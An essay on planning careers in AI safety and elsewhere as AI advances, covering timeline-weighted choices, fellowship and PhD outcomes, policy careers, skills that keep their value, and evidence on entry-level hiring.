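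That means fewer people can do anything about AI arriving in 2027, though that date isn't unlikely, since the AI Futures team expects a Superhuman AI Researcher that year unless someone slows AI down. The note also skips the years from 2028 to 2034, which include the median of Kokotajlo's March forecast. A newcomer who accepts the argument for early dates would do better to aim at around 2029 or 2030, when the field would still be smaller than in 2035 but they would have had enough time to become useful.

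### Who should plan for which dates

Two people with the same forecast can be right to plan for different dates, because their plans are worth different amounts. The hospital finance director already has the skills that a small AI safety organisation needs. Suppose starting now is worth 5, 5 and 4 to the director at the three dates, and taking a two-year degree first is worth 0, 5.5 and 5. With the student's credences of 30%, 40% and 30%, starting now scores 4.7 and the degree scores 3.7. The director should start now if the credence in the early date is above about 13%, while the threshold for the student is 42%, so if they share a credence between those figures, only the director should start now.

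Delaney would have staff at the leading AI companies and in key government posts plan for very early dates. Their positions may matter little in ten years if another company or country takes the lead. People working on how the world should be governed after AI are at the other extreme, since their work may matter most if there is plenty of time. Experienced people in other fields are in between. Many could be useful within a year, but they lose more than a student does if the career change fails.

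Kidd also asked his readers what would happen if everyone followed his exercise. If every student used the same figures, they would all choose to train, and one commenter worried that the field would then produce less research for several years. But with fewer people left to work on early arrival, each of them would count for more, and the early score for starting now would rise. Once it had risen from 4 to about 6.7, the student in the example would have no reason to prefer training. This is a good reason to look at what other people are doing before choosing, and especially to ask employers which posts they can't fill.

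### What would settle the question

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt thought that better estimates could change the answer and might be easy to get, because hardly anyone had tried to make them. More than ten years later, the main inputs are still guesses by small groups of people who know each other. Three kinds of evidence would help most.

Delaney suggested a study of what people in AI safety are doing now, sorted by when the work would be useful. Without it, nobody can say which dates are neglected, and people disagree even about whether the current mix leans too early or too late. A commenter on *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the Forethought note, thought people were giving far too little priority to middle and late dates. tlevin suspected that the field's mix was already close to what his weights implied. A reader of Delaney's essay proposed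 a table with kinds of work as rows and dates as columns, scored high, medium or low. Work that scored high in every column would suit people who are very unsure about the date.

Old research could also show how well people can prepare for distant dates. Someone could look at the AI safety work of 2015 to 2020, most of which came before modern chatbots, and check how much of it researchers still use. If they use very little, nearsightedness is a serious problem and research for 2040 should wait. If they use a good deal, Cotton-Barratt's relevance ratio of 1.5 may be too high, which would weaken the case for working on early dates.

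Finally, waiting to see whether AI arrives early would help the student less than it seems. "Early" in the table means before the training is finished, and a PhD begun in 2029 would also take years, so the early column would still matter if 2027 and 2028 passed without transformative AI. On Ord's forecast, the chance of arrival within five years is 20% today and would be about 25% in 2031 if nothing had happened by then. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, the chance of arrival during the next four-year presidential term would be 49% in January 2029 and still about 35% in January 2033. A student who postpones the PhD until the danger of being too late has passed could wait a long time.

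## How long it takes to become useful

In the invented example, the student's PhD has no value if AI arrives before the training ends, so the length of the training matters as much as the forecast. AI safety career advisers estimate that becoming useful takes from three months to several years, depending mostly on what a person can already do.

### The three-month route

Matt Beard, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, thinks efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can find a job in AI safety within three months. In his guide to doing so, they begin with a couple of dozen hours of reading and listening, which takes about seven weeks at half an hour a day. By the end they should be able to talk to someone in the field for 30 minutes about how fast AI might progress, which problems are most pressing and which organisations have a sensible plan. Employers sometimes turn down able, experienced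 applicants who can't do this.

Beard then recommends small tests of what a person enjoys and does well that fit into a weekend, such as a free technical course or a blog post about a think tank's report. Next, he suggests applying for jobs, with perhaps a quarter of applications going to dream jobs, half to the jobs that fit best, and the rest to safer jobs outside the field that teach a useful skill. Throughout, he wants people to meet as many insiders as they can and to publish a project of their own.

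The heads of 38 organisations gave similar advice in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025). They wanted to see published work because it shows whether an applicant can do the job. For preparation, they most often recommended a BlueDot course on the basics of AI safety. Several said that, outside technical research, such a course or a fellowship could be enough for someone who is talented or has one to three years' experience in a relevant skill.

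People without that skill need longer. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* suggests 20 to 200 hours of reading and conversations for people who already have some work experience, but one to three years of building a skill for most people at the start of a career. Todd told 80,000 Hours that anyone who applies and gets no offers should spend a year or two learning something useful in a startup, in government or in another cause, or help from their current job. The blog Cold Takes has also advised people to build skills outside AI jobs rather than rush into one that is a mediocre fit.

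The primer adds that spending a year to become 30% more productive is probably worthwhile, because important work on AI may continue for between four and 15 years. Over four years, the person would almost break even, since three years at 1.3 times their normal output equals 3.9 years of normal work. Over ten years, they would do the equivalent of 11.7 years of normal work. They would break even about four and a third years after starting to train. Three such years of training in a row would make them 2.2 times as productive, and they would break even about five and a half years after starting.

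Beard reports that almost everyone he has advised who found work in AI safety followed these steps. That could be true even if most people who followed them found no such work. Other accounts describe a slower process. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* tells readers to expect about a year of learning and job-hunting, and to make sure they can afford it. One job-seeker, in *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, sent 24 applications, then 27 more in the first four months of 2025, while also doing 27 hours of work tests. The job-seeker received 50 rejections.

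Experience doesn't always make the move into AI safety easier. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience describe it as the most complicated career change they have made. Several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about the field in weeks. A commenter doubted this was possible without a lot of individual mentoring, which hardly anyone provides. Neither view is backed by data, and both could be right about different jobs.

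### What happens to fellows

Fellowships are the usual way into research, and MATS publishes more about its own than most. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 programme. MATS allowed 804 to apply to individual mentors, the mentors ranked 189, and 126 received offers, which is 5.7% of all applicants. The rate was 6.4% for people interested in experimental research and 3.8% for those interested in policy and strategy. Competition has grown quickly. The smallest recent cohort, three before this one, had 878 completed applications, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

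A ten-week programme can take about a year from application to finish. Applications for the autumn 2026 MATS cohort closed on 7 June, and the programme ran from 28 September to 4 December. Fellows can then apply for six more months of funding, and MATS has recently accepted about 80% of those who did. Fellows from this cohort who stay for the extension will finish around the middle of 2027.

Many fellows also need more than one attempt. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2% of people who had applied before and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants were a quarter of the pool but nearly half of those ranked. They may have improved since their last attempt, or perhaps only the people who came close tried again. MATS can't tell which, because it doesn't ask applicants when they last applied.

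People who get into a fellowship seem to do very well. MATS says 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 are working on AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded organisations in the field. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships and also found about 80%, though Clay called the figure preliminary. Clay also found that 21.5% of these people did more than one fellowship, so the first often didn't lead straight to a job.

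In 2024, 72 MATS alumni, 46% of those who had been through the first four programmes, answered a survey. MATS reported that 49% of them had jobs or internships in AI alignment and 29% were doing independent research, a total of 78%. Alumni who had left the field had less reason to reply, so this may be too high. The share among all alumni of those programmes would be 36% if none of the people who didn't answer were still in the field, and 90% if all of them were. MATS was also tracing where every alumnus worked, mostly from public information. That would avoid this problem, and the 80% figure may come from that work.

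The 78% also includes people in precarious positions. One respondent had spent years applying for AI safety jobs and found living on short grants too stressful to continue. A survey in late 2025 found at least 83% of each cohort in AI safety organisations, but MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to take part, so it treats the results as an upper limit on what the programme achieves.

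Even a perfect count would not show what would have happened without the fellowship. MATS admits about one applicant in 18, and many of those it admits could have found another way into the field. If 60 of every 100 fellows would have entered the field anyway, an 80% success rate means the programme added 20. When alumni explained how MATS had helped, 32 mentioned skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A stronger CV helps a fellow get a job, but the field gains little if someone equally good would otherwise have taken it.

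There is some evidence on the other side. When MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of the people it rejected were very proficient and couldn't find better options. A fellowship may matter a great deal to people like that. But according to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, nobody seems to have taken up Clay's public request for help measuring how many fellows would have entered the field anyway.

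People rarely report failed attempts. Advisers remember the clients who found work, fellowships survey the people they admitted, and someone who gives up after six months has little reason to write about it. So nobody knows what share of those who try the three-month route succeed, or how long success typically takes.

A better study would follow everyone who starts. BlueDot, for example, could record the previous experience of everyone who enrols on a course in one month, then ask them after six, 12 and 24 months how many hours they have spent, how many jobs they have applied for and whether they have paid work in the field. MATS could compare its 126 successful applicants with the 63 whom mentors ranked but put on the waiting list. Mentors preferred the first group, but people just above and just below the cutoff should be similar. If most of the waiting list were working in AI safety by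 2028, the fellowship would have mattered less than the 80% figure suggests.

### Too many applicants and too few people

The latest estimate of the field's size, about 1,100 people in 2025, may be too low, since 80,000 Hours mentions a few thousand. Weronika Żurek reviewed about three years of published evidence in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) and found no reliable count for 2026. The last good count she knew of was Todd's, from 2023.

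Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. If the field has 1,100 people and grows by 40% in a year, it would add about 440 posts, or roughly one for every five fellows. A field of 3,000 growing at the same rate would add 1,200, or about one for every two. These ratios exaggerate the competition because some fellows already have jobs, return to a degree or do a second fellowship. Still, it seems unlikely that 80% of all fellows could find lasting work.

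Employers nevertheless say they can't fill important posts. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said the field lacked senior people to supervise newcomers. Organisations therefore hire researchers who need little supervision, and give more weight to a recommendation from a colleague who has worked with the candidate than to a degree or an interview. Some found three-month fellowship projects too short to show whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close guidance. A newcomer may get a job after three months and still need a year or more of supervision before contributing much.

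Outside research, the 38 leaders had most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Todd adds people who can run an organisation's operations or explain AI risk to the public. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, which covers three years of advertisements, finds that leadership posts usually call for management combined with operations, strategy or policy, and that research skills matter much less. Żurek heard that general posts can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of them suitable, and found few programmes that train people for such work. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, which total hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

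Żurek had been in the field only four months and warned that much of her evidence came from MATS and one large funder. Employers also have a reason to talk about shortages, since extra applicants are little trouble to them. But several sources agree that experienced managers are in short supply, which is encouraging for the hospital finance director.

Finance skills are less scarce. Żurek says that organisations can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field. The director could therefore start quickly in a finance role, but so could many others, so the counterfactual impact would be smaller. A head of operations is harder to find because the post needs both experience and a good understanding of AI safety. The director could keep the hospital job, spend four hours a week on reading and meetings, and reach 200 hours, the top of 80,000 Hours' range, in about a year.

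### Is a PhD worth the time?

A PhD takes three to seven years, depending on the country, so short timelines count against it more than against most training. But Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, argued in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023) that personal fit should matter much more than timelines in the decision.

Lawsen began with a harsher version of Ord's calculation for a new book, assuming that a PhD would delay a person's work by six years and that work after AGI would be worthless. A Metaculus forecast gave a 9% chance that AGI had already arrived, so a 91% chance that it had not, and a 41% chance that it would arrive more than six years later. Starting after the PhD would therefore keep 41/91, or 45%, of the value of starting now, and the PhD would have to make the person a bit more than twice as effective to make up for the delay. On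 Ord's current forecast, the same delay keeps about 76% of the value, so the person needs to become only 1.3 times as effective. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, it keeps 37%, and they need to become 2.7 times as effective.

Timelines matter a good deal if a PhD only delays useful work, but Lawsen thought it was closer to an entry-level research job. Collin Burns, for example, was in the second year of his PhD when he produced a paper that Lawsen thought worth citing. The alternative to a PhD also involves learning the basics, and some careers are almost closed to people without a PhD. Lawsen therefore expected the supervisor, the research group and the topic to matter more than the timeline forecast. He gave no figures for how much they matter, so this part of the argument rests on his experience as an adviser.

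One commenter replied that Lawsen had left out the field's growth, perhaps 40% a year. The commenter estimated that an extra year of work now could be worth three to ten times as much as one a decade later, which implies about two to four times as much as one six years later. If someone did no useful work during a PhD, it would then have to make them 2.5 to 5 times as effective to be worthwhile on Ord's forecast, and 5 to 11 times on Kokotajlo's.

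Lawsen accepted that growth belonged in the calculation but listed effects that work against it. A PhD mostly replaces a person's most junior years, which are worth least. Shortly before AGI arrives, researchers will know more about what it looks like, and a senior researcher becomes more valuable as juniors who need direction join the field. Leaving a PhD is also easier than getting into one later, which partly answers Delaney's point that short plans keep more choices open.

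Another commenter suggested that with shorter timelines, a PhD should have to be a better fit to be worth doing. This seems the most reasonable way to combine the two arguments. A PhD in 2027 could still be justified by an excellent supervisor working on AI safety, rather than by a general wish for more qualifications. Lawsen thought it looked like a mistake to start a PhD before checking whether you could go straight into work. The student has already checked and has a job offer.

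A researcher who left a German PhD in technical AI safety thinks a PhD is often a poor choice even as a job. In this account, most academic papers change nothing. Students have little computing power and no inside access to the most advanced models, they may wait months to learn whether an idea worked, and many are unhappy. Machine-learning employers care more about good work than degrees, which fits MATS's 2024 survey, where 80% of the alumni had no PhD.

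The same researcher also gives reasons to do a PhD. It leaves people free to pursue their own ideas and learn to judge which are worth pursuing, and a good university may be easier to get into than an AI safety organisation. A PhD may also have a larger counterfactual impact, because an AI safety organisation that loses one applicant will hire another who cares about the same problem, while a university might give the place to someone with no interest in it. A commenter added that a PhD is the easiest way for people without one to get paid to do research. Universities also supply the supervision that AI safety organisations say they lack.

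People can revisit this choice later. One MATS alumnus went back to a PhD at Imperial College London to develop an idea from the fellowship, and another paused a PhD to join Anthropic. The researcher in Germany set a date in advance to review the decision, and left when it came. The student could likewise accept the PhD and review the decision after a year, if leaving early would be realistic.

### Policy careers

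People who want to influence AI policy learn much of what they need inside government. People MATS interviewed said many strong technical candidates didn't understand how agencies, legislatures and regulations work, and couldn't learn enough about this from reading. The heads of organisations surveyed by 80,000 Hours thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty. Many posts also require living in Washington or Brussels, Żurek notes, and some require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree.

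An essay on policy careers from the summer of 2026 argues for planning over a much shorter period. It estimates that AI systems could take over all AI research in about four years, with a 10% chance that this will be possible within one. In an ordinary career, a person has a modest effect every year for 30 years or more, so spending the first few on credentials makes sense. If AI is about to transform the world, most of a career's effect may come in a few short, unpredictable periods when governments are suddenly ready to act.

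The writer compares this with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic in March 2020. Some of the people who mattered most had been writing pandemic plans for years, while others had no special preparation but were in the right place and reacted quickly. The writer advises doing useful policy work now, keeping the contacts and freedom needed to switch when an opportunity comes, and reconsidering the plan every few months. An idea that officials ignored in March may interest them by August. On these assumptions, the writer says it "seems insane" to spend six years on a PhD before doing anything useful.

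The essay is optimistic about newcomers because many policy problems are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start. The writer has seen many people go from knowing very little to being a leading expert on a narrow subject within 12 months. But these examples don't show how many others tried for a year without success. The pandemic example also supports long preparation, since people had to write the plans beforehand.

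People may still learn less from experience in policy than in other work. A grantmaker told Żurek that results come slowly and are hard to trace, so even experienced advocates often can't tell which of their actions helped. If so, a fourth or fifth year in government is worth more for the contacts and authority it brings than for what someone learns from it. That is a stronger reason to stay in a post that already gives access to decisions than to spend years preparing for such a post.

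In October 2026, Wiblin went further in a newsletter from 80,000 Hours (2026), telling readers to ask whether their project was their best opportunity to delay self-improving AI or stop it going wrong, and to move immediately if it wasn't. That advice suits an experienced official with several offers better than someone six months into a first government job, who has barely had time to make contacts. A junior post in a technology ministry would let the student learn how government works and be close to any sudden opening from the first year, which neither a long degree nor a series of three-month projects would do.

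## Which skills keep their value as AI improves

Whichever offer the student accepts, the first two years will be mostly work that AI is also learning to do, such as summarising evidence, writing code and drafting memos. The hospital finance director's budgets and forecasts are just as exposed to AI. Both need to know which of their skills will still be valuable in 2030. That depends more on how much of a job is left for people than on whether AI can help with it.

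### When AI does part of a job

Suppose a firm employs 90 analysts who spend a third of their hours collecting figures, and AI cuts that time to almost nothing. Each analyst can then produce at most 1.5 times as much, as in Narayanan's software teams. The number of analysts the firm needs depends on how many reports its customers order. If they ordered 900 a year before and still order 900, 60 analysts can write them. If lower prices raise orders to 1,350, the firm needs all 90, and if orders reach 1,800, it needs 120.

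The skills that AI lacks also become more valuable. When analysts collect figures themselves, one who interprets them twice as fast as colleagues produces 1.5 times as many reports as they do. Once AI does the collecting, the same analyst produces twice as many as they do. If AI then learns to interpret the figures too, the firm gains nothing from the analyst's speed. In *How not to lose your job to AI* (80,000 Hours, June 2025), Todd uses this pattern to argue that people should expect the value of many skills to rise before it falls.

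Todd gave radiologists as an example when he spoke to 80,000 Hours in May 2026. For years people have predicted that image recognition would put them out of work, yet their numbers have grown and they earn around $500,000 a year in the United States. Todd says this is because they spend only about a third of their time analysing images, and the rest on things like talking to patients and colleagues or deciding whether to trust a scan. He put the productivity gain from AI at 20% or 30%. AI would have to halve the time they spend on images to produce a 20% gain, and cut it by about 70% to produce a 30% gain.

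These figures fit Todd's account, but they would look much the same if AI had barely changed the work. Hospitals may be ordering more scans for other reasons, and pay can stay high whenever demand grows because radiologists take many years to train. A better test would compare hospitals that use AI to read scans with similar hospitals that don't.

After cash machines spread in the 1990s, the number of tellers per bank branch fell from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose. The number of branches must therefore have grown by more than about 62%, since 21 ÷ 13 is about 1.62. Todd says the rise in tellers lasted two decades, but his dates, from the mid-1990s to a peak in 2008, make it closer to 13 years. He thinks online banking probably caused the fall that followed.

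Other events may also have contributed to the rise and fall in teller numbers. A 1994 law let American banks open branches across state lines, so cheaper staffing may not be the only reason branches multiplied. Teller numbers peaked in the year of the financial crisis, but they kept falling long after the banks had recovered, which is easier to explain by customers no longer visiting branches.

Technology can create more jobs in an occupation while lowering their pay. London taxi drivers used to have to memorise the city's streets, until ride-hailing apps made this unnecessary. According to Todd, there are now three times as many drivers and their pay has fallen by about 20%. AI could do something similar in medicine by letting nurses take on work that now needs a doctor.

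### Ninety-nine per cent and one hundred per cent

The same arithmetic applies to a whole economy. Suppose AI and robots do 99% of today's tasks at almost no cost, and the other 1% is essential and has to be done by people. If everyone moves into that 1%, the economy can produce up to 100 times as much. Human work is then the only thing in short supply, so wages can rise by a similar factor. If AI learns the last 1% as well, no employer will pay a person more than a machine would cost, so if the machine costs ten cents an hour, a person's work is worth ten cents an hour too.

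Epoch AI has built a much more detailed model, in which automation spreads through the economy task by task. 80,000 Hours reports that under the model's default assumptions, wages rise about tenfold by 2037, then collapse as AI takes over the last human tasks. Wages keep rising for several years after AI can do every task, because deploying it takes time. But if 1% of tasks are never automated, wages in the model never stop rising.

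This result holds only if people can't or won't do without the human 1%. Todd points out that most couples would prefer live musicians at their wedding but use a recording because it is much cheaper. A law that requires human judges might not survive if AI judges were faster, cheaper and demonstrably fairer. On the other hand, farming once employed most people and now employs a few per cent in rich countries, and the work that machines couldn't do grew to make up most of the economy. Todd says he doesn't know which outcome is more likely.

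He argues that in either case people should next learn the skills that will gain value soonest. That is right only if those skills keep gaining value for long enough to justify the time spent learning them, which is far from certain if AI improves quickly.

### Todd's four traits

Todd expects a skill to gain value if it has several of the traits below.

| Trait | Skill that has it | Skill that lacks it |
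|---|---|---|
| Hard for AI | Building a company, which takes years and has no clearly correct answers | Routine financial analysis |
| Needed to put AI to use | Writing clear instructions for AI agents and checking their work | Making suits by hand, which AI can't do but doesn't need |
| Produces something people would buy much more of | Healthcare or software | Filing tax returns, which most people need once a year |
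| Hard for other people to learn | Wiring a data centre | Waiting at tables in an expensive restaurant |

Qureshi's summary of the May interview lists "human touch" as the last trait, meaning the value people place on having a person do the work, as with nannies or religious leaders. In the article, this is only one reason a job may be hard to automate. The difference affects pay. Customers may want a human waiter however good robots become, but many people can learn to do the job, so Todd expects waiters' wages to rise only about as fast as the economy.

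Of the four traits, being hard for AI is the most likely to disappear. In June 2025 Todd wrote that AI could handle software tasks of about an hour but was not great at new conceptual insights, and that it might be decades away from handling the messiest long projects. The time horizons METR measures have since grown far beyond an hour, and AI has supplied the main ideas for important proofs. Demand and the need for human oversight have changed less. It is hard to argue that preparing the finance director's monthly accounts has any of the four traits, but deciding which ward to close, and answering to the board for that decision, has the first two.

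Todd disagrees with people who conclude that students should learn a trade instead because robots are further behind than chatbots, at least for a student who could get a job in consulting. Current pay matters as well as how a skill's value will change, and most office jobs still pay much more than plumbing. For example, with invented figures, suppose an office worker's pay starts at $100,000 and falls by 3% a year, while a plumber's starts at $60,000 and rises by 3% a year. The plumber wouldn't earn more until the ninth year, and the student would also have spent time and money on retraining. Todd would rather the student look for office work that involves management, social skills or messy problems.

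The argument assumes that the student can get the office job. Gaines's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes Irene Chang, an engineering graduate who applied for about 450 jobs, had 19 interviews and got no offers. Todd agrees that the case for a trade has become stronger for people who were already undecided, and electricians who work on data centres in Virginia have seen large pay rises. But the advantage of physical work may not last long either. On the Super Data Science Podcast's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026), Todd said that the world's car factories, if converted, might make about a billion robots a year, roughly the number he thinks it would take to automate all manual jobs. The estimate only compares the weights of cars and robots, and a robot's hands are much harder to make than a car.

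### What has happened to young workers

The most detailed evidence on entry-level jobs comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which handles payroll for American firms. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compared workers of different ages.

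Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while it rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed groups were therefore 19% smaller than if they had kept pace (89% of their starting level instead of 110%). Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%. The gap came from hiring, since young people in exposed jobs didn't leave or lose them more often than others. Base pay changed little, although the data exclude bonuses and shares.

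Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% more where use of AI to do the task was one standard deviation higher, and the difference shrank with age. Use of AI to help a person was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. Experienced workers also did better in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't easily write down. These results fit Todd's first two traits well, but the study can't prove that AI caused them.

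Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), economists at Google, which sells AI, blame interest rates instead in *Looking for the Ladder*. They found that job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, as the Federal Reserve began to raise rates and more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Almost half of the fall in young workers in software and customer service had already happened by June 2023, when few companies could have reorganised around a chatbot.

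They also show how a general slowdown in hiring can look like a decline specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation has the same number of workers at every age, and for a year it hires nobody and loses nobody. A quarter of the 22- to 25-year-olds turn 26 and no one replaces them, so the group shrinks by 25%. Every older group stays the same size, because younger colleagues move up into it.

Interest rates explain the beginning of the gap better than its later growth. In February, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) replied that interest rates affect employment generally but are a poor explanation for such a large fall in entry-level hiring. Rates later stabilised and fell, but on the same measure the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the August estimate.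 The sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

Jobs exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic in 2020, and young workers' employment in them rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs. It has since fallen by about 30 points on the same measure. About 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and the other 17 took relative employment below its level in 2018 and 2019.

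The Harvard economist David Deming told Gaines he suspects that remote work has made employers less willing to hire beginners, whom they would have to train from a distance. The New York Fed has found that companies are less likely to take on recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely. The economists Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI. In the payroll data, however, allowing for remote work reduces the gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI only from about 18 to 15 points, and the gap also appears in jobs that nobody can do from home.

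Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap falls from about 18 points to 9. If graduates are struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the lower figure is the better estimate of AI's effect. But if AI hurts graduates because it is good at what universities teach, adjusting for education hides part of that effect.

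Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago made a different objection to Gaines. If AI were replacing beginners, the companies that spend most on it should be hiring fewer of them. But a study of more than 21,000 American firms by Ramp and Revelio Labs found that the number of entry-level staff at the heaviest spenders grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted AI. This is evidence against simple replacement, but it doesn't show that AI creates entry-level jobs, because growing companies may buy more of everything. In Denmark, Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard also found a decline among early-career workers, and concluded that AI was not the cause.

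National surveys show a smaller gap for the youngest workers than the payroll records do. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data and only 2 in the American Community Survey, where the true gap could easily have been zero. In professional, information and financial services the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the difference between the sources comes from education, health and public administration, so the student's ministry job may be less exposed than a similar job at a bank.

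*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but didn't change the result. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who can't find work as an analyst and takes a job in a shop still counts as employed.

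French data again suggest that the change is in hiring. Bertheau's *L’IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes* (2026) reports that since late 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3% in the jobs most exposed to generative AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed, without a wave of layoffs. The evidence as a whole makes it likely that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some office jobs, but nobody can yet separate its effect from those of remote work and a weak market for graduates. This gives the student good reason to value an offer already in hand, but not enough reason to rule out a whole profession.

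### Research when AI has the ideas

Todd's article recommends becoming a true expert, partly because original ideas should be among the last things AI learns. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their method uses no random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the network, a combination computer scientists had sought for decades. Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that they described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI". Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas.

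This problem was already famous and experts would recognise an answer, so nobody had to discover that it was worth solving. Few problems in AI safety are so well defined. A researcher who worries that models might hide their abilities has to decide what hiding would look like, which experiment could detect it and what result would change anyone's mind. If AI makes answers easier to get, good questions become more valuable. METR's November tests of evaluation design suggest that people still have an advantage here.

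Checking results also becomes more valuable. Suppose a result used to take ten days, eight to produce and two to check. A researcher who checked twice as fast saved one day in ten, and so produced 11% more. If AI does the eight days of production, checking twice as fast doubles the researcher's output. Todd told 80,000 Hours that this is already happening to software engineers, who each manage around ten agents and feel busier than before because they can't review the code fast enough.

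Checking mathematical proofs may be one of the first reviewing skills to lose its value, because software can verify a proof line by line once someone has written it in a formal language. Judging whether an experiment measured the right thing is much harder to automate. OpenAI's agents still fail at many short research tasks, and someone has to notice which ones. As their success rate rises, there will be fewer mistakes to find, but reviewers who rarely see a mistake may become worse at spotting them.

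Directing agents is a less stable skill, because the size of the tasks agents can do changes so quickly. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours to a working month of about 160 hours in nine months, and to a working year of 2,000 hours in just under two years. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, reaching a working year would take about three and a half years. These projections cover only tasks with checkable answers. Someone who has learned to divide a project into one-day pieces may soon find that agents divide it better, but knowing what the project is for should stay useful for longer.

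Khanna and colleagues could check the proof because they had learned to write proofs themselves. A beginner who has agents produce everything may never develop the judgement needed to check their work. One way to build it is to attempt some problems unaided, or to predict how an experiment will turn out before the agent runs it, and keep a record of the mistakes. This is slower at first, so an employer who wants results this month may not allow it. A good supervisor would, which is a reason to prefer a PhD or fellowship that trains judgement over one that mostly needs extra labour.

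Todd told the Super Data Science Podcast that no skill is sure to keep its value, and that the best anyone can do is keep moving to whatever task is holding AI back. He also thinks AI engineers might never need to leave their field, since AI may be able to do everything else soon after it can do their work. The advice to keep moving is sensible for people who can learn quickly and afford to change direction, but it is little help to someone who needs two years to learn a new skill.

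### What two years of study are worth

Suppose the student could spend two years learning a skill that makes a person's work 40% more valuable at today's prices. The student gives up two years of ordinary work, then earns a premium for 30 years. The premium shrinks by a fixed proportion every year, including the two years of study. If it shrinks by 10% a year, it is 32% in the first year after study and 29% in the next. The table gives the totals in years of ordinary work, ignoring fees and interest.

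| Yearly loss of the premium | Extra value over 30 years | Gain or loss after the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0 | +10.0 |
| 5% | 5.7 | +3.7 |
| 10% | 3.1 | +1.1 |
| 15% | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| 20% | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| 30% | 0.7 | −1.3 |

Even a 5% annual loss removes more than half of the benefit, and the course stops being worthwhile at a loss of just under 15% a year. Nobody has measured how fast particular skills are losing value. The 19% payroll gap built up over 43 months, or about 6% a year. If the value of training for an exposed job fell at that rate, the student would still gain about three years' worth of work. But the gap is in jobs, not in the value of a skill, and many things besides AI may have contributed to it.

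It may also be a poor guide to the next few years. In the May interview, Todd imagined an AI that can do 0.5% of a job and improves eightfold each year. It could do 4% of the job after one year, 32% after two and nearly all of it after three, so workers would get almost no warning from the early figures.

A skill that follows Todd's pattern would gain value and then lose it suddenly. Suppose the 40% premium grows by a fifth each year until AI masters the skill, and then disappears. In the first three years after the course, the premium would be 58%, 69% and 83%, which adds up to 2.1 years of work. The course therefore just breaks even if AI masters the skill five years after the student enrols, and the student loses about 0.7 years if AI takes only four. So a skill can be a bad one to start learning now even if it is becoming more valuable.

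If someone thinks their work would count for nothing after transformative AI arrives, the chance of its arrival lowers the expected value of each future year of work. Ord's 20% chance over five years is about 4% a year. With that and a 5% loss in the premium, the course leaves the student about 1.5 years ahead. Greenblatt's 50% chance of automated AI research is about 13% a year. If the student's work would lose its value once AI research is automated, the course leaves them about 0.3 years behind.

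Useful work during the training matters more than a small change in the forecast. If the student produces half as much as a full-time worker while studying, they lose one year of work instead of two, and the course is worthwhile as long as the premium shrinks by less than about 23% a year. 80,000 Hours warns against starting long training such as medicine or a PhD without thinking hard about the alternatives, but lists useful work along the way as one reason to do it anyway. The student should therefore ask the PhD supervisor what previous students had produced by the end of their second year, and ask the employer how much of the first year's work an AI agent could already do.

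## Whether to give now or invest and give later

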